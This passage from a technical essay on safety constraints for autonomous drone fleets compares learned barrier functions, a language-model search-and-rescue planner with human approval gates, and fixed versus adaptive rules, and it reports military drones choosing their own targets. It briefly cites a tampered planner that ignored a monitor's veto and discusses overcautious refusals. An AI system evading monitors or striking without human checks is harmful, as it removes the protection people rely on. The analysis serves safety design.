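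With 128 ground robots, the 98.9% safety rate means that an average of 1.4 robots broke the separation rule in a run of at most 90 seconds. When Kim and colleagues left car-like robots out of the training and added them in the tests, the average safety rate was 86.1%, compared with 97.7% when training had included every type. A car-like robot can't turn on the spot, and no robot in that training had the same limitation. The average was 98.2% for robots that could only drive forwards, but the training for that test had included similar cars that could also reverse.

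The safety rate of the simulated five-drone cable teams fell from 76.2% to 72.4% when 2% of messages were lost, and to 61.4% when 5% were lost. By comparison, the eight quadcopters that Phillips and colleagues flew outdoors lost about 40% of their messages. Stronger noise in the distance sensors reduced the simulated teams' safety rate to 52.6%. An ordinary penalty for breaking the rules, with a well-chosen weight, gave about the same overall balance of safety and reward as DGPPO. But DGPPO brought the load within 10 centimetres of its goal in 84% of runs, compared with 59% for the penalty.

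The real cable teams outperformed these rates. Three drones delivered the load in all ten scenarios, and teams of five and three carried separate loads past each other without colliding. However, one team of six stalled half a metre from its goal.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a barrier learned in simulation can protect real drones if each one always stays within a known distance of its commanded position. They report average position errors, mostly 3 to 5 centimetres, but no maximum. Their drones flew 20 centimetres apart and the simulated rule required 18, so two drones that each strayed just over a centimetre towards the other would have broken it. The proof also doesn't account for the team's decision to multiply the policy's acceleration commands by 15, a factor they found by trial.

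### Checking a learned barrier

To prove that a learned barrier works, engineers must show that it rates no dangerous state as safe, and that every state it rates as safe has a command that satisfies the barrier condition. If the policy controls the drone without a filter, they must also show that the policy always chooses such a command.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learner–verifier arrangement in which one program trains the barrier and another checks it by solving an optimisation problem. If the verifier finds a state where the condition fails, the engineers can add that state to the training data and retrain the barrier. If it shows that no such state exists, they have a proof that the condition holds, at least for the equations of motion they gave the verifier.

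Testing sample states can also prove that the condition holds everywhere, if the samples are close enough together. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.02 at every tested state, and its value can't change by more than 1 per metre. It then holds within 2 centimetres of each test point. Covering a cube of air 60 metres across would take more than 6 billion points, before allowing for different speeds or other aircraft. The GCBF+ paper says it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that its networks always keep the system safe.

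A neural network also produces a value for inputs unlike any in its training data, and that value may give no sign that it is unreliable. In GCBF+ training, every neighbouring robot followed the same policy, and the team's explanation of why the method works assumes that the others also do so in flight, but a technician doesn't follow that policy. The obstacle sensors report positions without velocities, so their readings don't distinguish a walking technician from a post. In one flight test, the drones avoided an obstacle that someone moved at up to the drones' top speed, which is encouraging, but the test covered only an obstacle the size of a small drone.

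A monitor can detect some unfamiliar situations. In the example fleet, it could switch to the fallback controller if an aircraft's speed, the wind or the number of neighbours went outside the range covered in training. The team could also train five barrier networks and treat a large disagreement between them as a warning. This would miss errors that all five shared, and shared errors are likely if the networks learned from the same data.

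### A language model as mission planner

Cleland-Huang and colleagues use a language model to decide what a search-and-rescue swarm should do, but not to steer the drones. Tian and colleagues separate the two jobs in the same way. Their "brain" layer holds the language model, a "cerebellum" layer turns its decisions into flight, and a "harness" layer monitors the result and applies guardrails.

In the search-and-rescue design, called CAIRN, the language model starts work when a drone's camera finds a possible clue. It then:

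1. judges whether the clue is relevant to the missing person;
2. works out what the clue implies for the search;
3. proposes a search strategy and a ranked list of tasks;
4. lists safety, legal and ethical concerns about the plan;
5. decides whether a person needs to approve anything.

The system retrieves written guidance for these steps from a database that began with 73 entries on search-and-rescue practice.

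A separate probability model limits what the drones may do without asking. It keeps a probability for each of five strategies and raises one when a clue supports it. In one of the paper's examples, searching the region around the person's last known position has a probability of 65% and searching waterways has 12%. If a drone then finds the missing child's red hat in a lake, the strongest kind of clue multiplies the waterways figure by 1.8. After rescaling so that everything adds up to 100%, the new probability is

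$$\frac{0.12 \times 1.8}{1 + 0.12 \times 0.8} \approx 20\%.$$

Region search is still ahead at 59%. The drones may act alone within the leading strategy, but a person must approve a switch away from it. When several strategies are almost tied, the drones may switch among them but must notify the operator.

A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without approval, but it queues tasks that require much more time or other resources for a person or the swarm's global planner to approve. Three more language-model programs, called advocates, review the plan for safety, ethics and compliance with rules such as Part 107. If they can't agree, a person decides.

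The strategy and cost tests don't measure danger to people. A low flight along a trail could fit the leading strategy and have a low cost, yet endanger volunteers walking there. The safety advocate might object, but it is also a language model and could make the same mistake as the planner.

The last safeguard is a fixed safety envelope, with limits such as a minimum altitude, a maximum range, virtual fences and a battery reserve. No plan from the language model can override it. A minimum altitude gives the crew little protection during launch and landing, so the example fleet would add its 10-metre rule to the envelope. The fleet's designers should also decide which limits an operator may lift. Letting an operator send drones into restricted airspace may be reasonable in a rescue, but that permission shouldn't remove a fence that protects people on the ground.

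### How the team tested CAIRN

The evaluation used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, in a simplified simulation with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In the mission that the paper describes, seven drones searched for a girl near a lake. The model classed a pair of spectacles as irrelevant and a doll as relevant, and sent a drone to inspect a red object that turned out to be unrelated. After another drone found the girl's hat at the lake, an operator approved a change of strategy and the swarm found her on the shore.

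This shows that the parts can work together, but Cleland-Huang and colleagues give no success rate over many missions. They chose many of the probabilities themselves and had GPT-4o describe the clue images before the missions began. They also left takeoff and collision avoidance out of the simulation, so it couldn't show whether the swarm would keep away from its crew.

Each step took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five steps above would take two and a half to almost four minutes. At 15 m/s, an aircraft flies at least 2.2 kilometres in that time. The model's answers could also be inconsistent. When the missing cyclist had a red bicycle, one reply called a blue bicycle relevant to the search and another correctly called it irrelevant.

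These delays and errors come from an early system. Newer models are much more capable, so the results don't show what language-model planners can do in late 2026. In their 2026 survey, Tian and colleagues still count long missions and predicting physical consequences among the main challenges for drones.

### Written constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before judging an instruction. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model generate such rules from pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports. The model then revised the rules to handle cases the first versions had missed.

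For the example fleet, a first draft might include the rule "never fly towards a person". A model checking the draft for problems might find that this rule would stop a drone from taking a first-aid kit to an injured hiker, and add an exception for medical deliveries. The exception is sensible, but it allows a drone to approach someone. A person should therefore review every amendment, and no amendment should be able to change the 10-metre limit in the safety filter. A drone could still lower the kit 10 metres from the hiker.

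Sermanet and colleagues tested their rules on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions. Their scores measure how often a model agrees with human judges, so a high score can hide dangerous errors. If 100 of 1,000 instructions are dangerous, a model that approves every instruction still agrees with the judges 90% of the time. For a fleet, the important figure is the share of dangerous instructions that the model approves.

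Google DeepMind released a second version of the benchmark in 2025. It adds videos in which a scene turns from safe to unsafe, and tests whether a model recognises the danger and identifies when to intervene. Judging video is closer to a drone's job than judging a written description, but the model doesn't control a drone during the test.

### Judging a scene and controlling a vehicle

A model that controls a vehicle depends on sensors for the relevant facts, must answer before the situation changes, and needs the vehicle to carry out its decision. When a model only judges a described scene, it already has the facts and can usually take its time.

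Suppose the example fleet's camera detects the technician 98% of the time, a model judges the danger correctly 99% of the time, and its answer arrives in time on 95% of occasions. If these are independent, the whole chain works

$$0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 92\%$$

of the time, although a benchmark of described scenes would report 99%. A better model could raise the middle figure to 100%, but the chain would still fail about 7% of the time. To find out how well a model protects people in flight, the team has to test it with live sensors, real delays and a vehicle that has to stop.

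## Choosing between fixed rules and learned constraints

Most safety constraints mix written and learned parts. In the example fleet's 10-metre rule, people chose the distance, but a trained camera system finds the technician. For each constraint, the designers must decide which parts stay fixed and which the software may learn or adjust.

### The case for fixed rules

Giacomossi and colleagues build their monitor on fixed thresholds because airworthiness standards require deterministic behaviour, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. Swarm planners are often not deterministic. In the paper's design, the planner can reorganise the swarm freely, but engineers set the monitor's thresholds and response time before the flight.

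Engineers can read a fixed rule, prove what follows from it and measure how quickly it acts. Someone can also take responsibility for it. If an investigator asks why the example fleet keeps 10 metres from people, the designers can show the calculation behind that distance and name the person who approved it.

Giacomossi and colleagues also criticise swarms that adapt when a member weakens, because many such designs assume that the weakened drone can still negotiate with the others. If its software freezes at the moment a motor fails, the other drones never detect the fault. A fixed monitor on separate hardware still could.

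A fixed rule also doesn't weaken after a run of good luck. If software shortened the 10-metre distance by 1% after every working day without an injury, the distance would be about 5 metres after 70 such days. But 70 eight-hour days without an injury show only that injuries probably happen less than once in 190 hours, and the hazard table allows one fatal collision with an operator in ten million hours.

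The usual objection to fixed rules is that nobody can write one for every case. Cleland-Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible to define in advance what every possible clue means to a search. For example, a backpack at the start of a trail may be important if it matches the missing hiker's, but much less so if the missing person is a child. This is a good reason to let software interpret clues, but a weaker one for letting it decide how close to fly to people, because a propeller is equally dangerous whatever the drone is looking for.

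Designers of safety rules can still fail to foresee some situations, as probably happened with the 80-metre rule when the drone boat was under tow. Writing the rule's assumptions into a contract helps only if the vehicle can detect when one of them is false, which a boat without a tow-line sensor can't do.

Fixed rules can also conflict. A drone can't obey both "land at once if the position is lost" and "stay 10 metres from everyone" if the technician is underneath. Because people wrote both rules, designers can use a model checker to search for such conflicts before the flight, and they can rank the rules. Conflicts between learned constraints are harder to find.

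Excessive caution is a more serious problem, because the crew may respond by switching the rule off. If false detections stop each aircraft in the example fleet twice an hour, the operators face a stop every 90 seconds. Giacomossi and colleagues list needless intervention by the monitor as a hazardous failure, alongside missing a fault. The designers should improve the detector that causes the false stops and keep the distance unchanged. They can also prevent the rule from being switched off while any motor has power.

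### The case for learned and adaptive constraints

Colby Adcock runs Scout AI, an American defence startup. He says adaptive autonomy is a break from older military systems that can only follow static scripts, according to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. In the company's test in California, a large AI model planned the mission and smaller models ran a ground vehicle and its drones. One of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck, and nobody intervened during the attack.

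Andreas Hellander, head of the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, argues in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city, so he wants to release several new versions in a single day. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) adds that camouflage, arctic conditions and new kinds of target make an unchanging model less accurate over time.

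Nobody can write a formula for how a technician in a hooded coat looks through fog, but a neural network can learn to recognise one from pictures. Learning can also account for wear. If ageing motors reduce an aircraft's braking from 5 m/s² to 4.5, it needs 2.5 metres more to stop from top speed. A stopping distance measured when the aircraft was new would then be wrong, but software that measured every stop could correct it. Wind and crowding also change too quickly for people to keep rewriting the rules.

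Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, argue that designers of military robots should aim to outperform humans, not to build an infallible machine. By that standard, a learned wind margin can sometimes be wrong, but it should be better than the one a person would otherwise choose. That would not be hard in the Melbourne case, where the pilot measured the wind only on the ground.

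But a learned constraint can fail badly on data unlike its training data. Jacobs quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thinks the United States needs military AI to stay competitive but warns that its reliability is hard to verify. A monitor that watches for unfamiliar conditions can't react to one it doesn't measure, such as the colour of the technician's coat.

Learned models may also change without anyone reviewing them. Scaleout says updated models can go out to whole swarms "without manual intervention", and its *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) describes field computers that train and deploy models on site, with no connection to a central server. These models recognise objects and don't set safety distances, but a change to a person detector affects whom the 10-metre rule protects.

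A fleet that uses learned constraints does not have to install updates automatically. The example fleet could collect data all day, train a new detector overnight and repeat the detection trials before installing it. This would be slower than Hellander wants. The delay may be a serious disadvantage in a war, but a civil fleet can keep flying with the previous version or stay away from people in the meantime.

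After an injury, it is also hard to find out why a learned constraint failed. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* promises a complete audit trail that records every version of a model. The trail would show which version was flying, but not why it failed to detect the technician. Investigators could learn more by replaying the camera's recording and changing the light or the clothing until the model detected the person. Scaleout's design keeps raw data on the device, so a fleet using that design should also protect the recording from a crash.

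### Who may loosen a margin

Whether an adaptive margin is safer depends on the fixed margin it replaces. Suppose the example fleet brakes at 5 m/s² in calm weather and 4 m/s² in a strong tailwind, which blows 10% of the time. At top speed, an aircraft must react 40 metres from a person in calm weather and 45.6 metres away in the wind. The adaptive rule switches between the two distances, but its wind sensor misses 1% of windy periods.

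| Rule | Reaction distance at top speed | Share of time when it is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for calm weather | 40 m | 10% |
| Adaptive | 40 m or 45.6 m | 0.1% |
| Fixed for strong wind | 45.6 m | 0% |

Adaptation is much safer than the calm-weather rule and slightly less safe than the strong-wind rule. Its advantage over the strong-wind rule is that, in calm weather, the circle around the technician in which aircraft must slow down is 23% smaller.

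These figures are invented. A real comparison would need flights under both rules at the same site, with a mannequin in place of the technician. If one rule led to breaches in 1% of encounters and the other in 0.5%, a trial would need about 4,700 encounters under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one encounter a minute, that is about 78 hours of flying per rule. The Scaleout and Scout AI demonstrations can't be used for this comparison, because the published accounts of each describe only one kind of system.

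Overestimating an aircraft's braking is much more dangerous than underestimating it. If the software wrongly lowers its braking estimate from 5 m/s² to 4, the fleet loses 5.6 metres of space. If it wrongly raises the estimate to 6 m/s², an aircraft can come within 36.25 metres of the technician before it has to brake. If the true figure is 4, the aircraft would then stop about 0.6 metres from the technician, within reach of the propellers, even with perfect position data.

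Software should therefore be allowed to tighten a margin but not to loosen it beyond the limit people have approved. At present, the person at the ground station can often exceed that limit. Training slides from starcopter, a drone company, show a control program in which the user sets the size of the virtual fence and chooses whether a drone that crosses it triggers a warning, holds its position or returns, so a user in a hurry could choose a large fence and only a warning.

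Anyone who would lose protection should have a say in the decision. The technician should be able to refuse a shorter distance, just as the towboat's captain should be able to refuse autonomy during a tow. Passers-by can't be asked, so their distance should not shrink during operation. The evidence should be measurements of what the margin covers, such as stopping distances in the same wind. A long period without accidents is not enough, as the 70-day example shows.

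Asking for approval each time could overwhelm the operators. If each of the twenty aircraft asked once an hour, a request would arrive every three minutes, and people would soon approve them without looking. It is better to approve a small table before the flight:

| Measured wind | Braking the software may assume | Reaction distance at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 4 to 8 m/s | 4 m/s² | 45.6 m |
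| Above 8 m/s | None | Slow down and land |

An aircraft moves to a stricter row immediately but returns to a looser one only after two wind sensors have given low readings for ten minutes. If it could never return, one gust would leave the fleet with the strictest margin all day. The aircraft can't add rows or change the numbers.

Tightening a constraint can also cause problems. Suppose the technician is 26 metres from a public path and aircraft fly between them. Keeping 10 metres from each leaves a corridor 6 metres wide. If the software raises the minimum distance from the technician to 15 metres, the corridor shrinks to 1 metre, which is too narrow for an aircraft whose position estimate may be off by 3 metres. The software should stop sending aircraft into the corridor before it raises the minimum distance.

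### Fixed limits around learned estimates

The table is an example of a middle position. People fix the form of the rule and its outer limits, software estimates the quantities inside it, and a person approves any loosening. For the reaction distance in metres, the rule could be

$$D = 10 + 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2\hat{a}}, \qquad \hat{a} \le 5,$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the person and $\hat{a}$ is the software's estimate of the braking. A learned model may supply $\hat{a}$, but it can't change the equation, remove the 10 metres or assume braking better than 5 m/s².

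Cleland-Huang and colleagues use a similar arrangement for the search itself. If a search along trails finds nothing, their software lowers the estimated probability that the person is near a trail, but only after the drones have covered a minimum share of the area, such as 60%. This keeps a few empty trails from ending that part of the search too early.

Even advocates of adaptive autonomy keep some fixed rules. Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer, told Wired that the company's software operates under defined rules of engagement. According to a Scout AI press release, the program that plans the mission also enforces limits on timing, priorities and authority. If nothing else enforces those limits, the arrangement is weak, because a faulty planner could ignore them, just as the tampered program in Borghoff and colleagues' simulation ignored the monitor's veto.

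The middle position moves much of the problem to the sensors. Scaleout's drone, for example, estimates distance from an object's apparent size and the normal size for that type of object. The company reports that repeated estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the target's true position. Its targets were vehicles, which keep the same height, but a technician who crouches could look smaller and so seem farther away than they are.

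If the software assumes that a person is 1.7 metres tall, a technician who crouches to a height of 1 metre looks farther away than they are. At a true distance of 12 metres, the estimate is

$$12 \times \frac{1.7}{1.0} = 20.4 \text{ metres.}$$

The simple safety filter would then allow an approach at 3.9 m/s instead of 0.9 m/s, because it would be applying the 10-metre rule correctly to an overestimated distance. Averaging repeated estimates wouldn't help, because they would all be too long for the same reason.

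Moving the problem to the sensors is still worthwhile because a team can test sensors in ways it can't test "do no harm." It can measure how often a camera misplaces a crouching person, and it can add a sensor that measures distance directly. But the fixed limit protects people only as well as the sensors locate them, so the evidence that the sensors work needs to be as strong as the evidence for the filter.

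### A strike inside an area that people drew

A fixed outer limit can still leave the choice of target to the drone. In a military demonstration in January 2026, a Swedish drone searched for targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, people set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot could take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

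Scaleout, the developer, doesn't mention a map in its account. It describes a strike demonstration in the Swedish Arctic in which the drone ranked targets by "mission-configurable criteria" and had no operator in the loop during the pursuit. This may have been a different flight, because Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate tests and an engineering vehicle isn't among the three target types Scaleout lists.

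If both the map and the criteria applied, people decided where the drone could attack and what it should look for, and the drone chose the vehicle. That limits the drone's choices but doesn't control who else is nearby. The mission took just under 320 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 m/s to cover almost 480 metres and enter an area that was empty when the operator drew it.

A strike in Ukraine shows how serious this gap can be. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian commanders and investigators quoted in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, people sent the drone to the general area and its software then chose the target, most likely propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports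 that the drone hit a wall and its wreckage killed the three. The claim that AI chose the target comes from one side in the war, though investigators say the wreckage they examined supports it. If the claim is right, having people choose the area did not protect the civilians inside it.

An armed fleet needs limits on where a target may be and who may be near it, and a person should check those limits immediately before the fleet fires. In a DARPA test, four ground vehicles moved and detected targets on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory, an adviser at DARPA, as saying "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." That approval protects a soldier standing beside the target only if the soldier appears in the operator's picture.

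### How to choose

For each constraint, the designers can ask four questions:

1. **Can the fleet measure the hazard directly?** If it can, a fixed rule is usually enough. If software has to interpret an image, it needs a learned estimate, with a fixed rule for what to do when the estimate is uncertain.
2. **How fast do conditions change?** If they change faster than a person can review them, the software needs to adapt within limits approved beforehand. If they change over days, a person can update the rule between flights.
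3. **How severe is the harm?** If someone could die or suffer a serious injury, the software may tighten the constraint but not loosen it beyond the approved limits.
4. **What evidence exists?** If the team hasn't tested a condition, the fleet should use the most cautious tested setting or not fly.

The answers for the example fleet are:

| Constraint | Measurement | Pace of change | Worst harm | Evidence needed | Choice |
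|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from people | Needs a trained camera to find them | Seconds | Death | Braking and detection trials | Fixed 10 m minimum; learned detector |
| Arming | Direct: plug and power sensor | Seconds | Serious injury | Model check and wear tests | Fixed; two people must act |
| Area limit | Direct, if the position is accurate | Days | Death | Site survey and drift tests | Fixed in flight; people update the map |
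| Landing site | Needs a camera to see whether a pad is empty | Seconds | Death | Detection trials at each pad | Fixed list; software may reject a pad |
| Wind margin | Direct: wind and braking | Seconds | Death | Braking tests at each wind speed | Adaptive within an approved table |
| Task refusal | Partly: some dangers need judgement | Minutes | Death | Trials with dangerous and harmless orders | Fixed refusals; a model may add others |

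Arming is the clearest case for a fixed rule. A sensor can detect whether the plug is in place, the rule doesn't depend on the weather, and letting a motor start sooner after previous starts went well has no benefit.

The landing list needs one exception. When every reserved pad is out of reach or occupied, an aircraft still has to land somewhere, and its camera may be the only way to find empty ground. The team can permit a camera-guided landing off the list only in this case, and should treat it as an emergency even if nobody is hurt.

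Task refusal means declining an order that would endanger someone. The fleet should always refuse an order to fly within 10 metres of a person. A language model could also flag an order that breaks no written rule but may still endanger someone, such as an order to search a trail that volunteers are using. An operator may overrule the model, since it will sometimes be wrong and the search may be urgent, but may not overrule the 10-metre rule. The model must not be able to refuse or delay a stop command.
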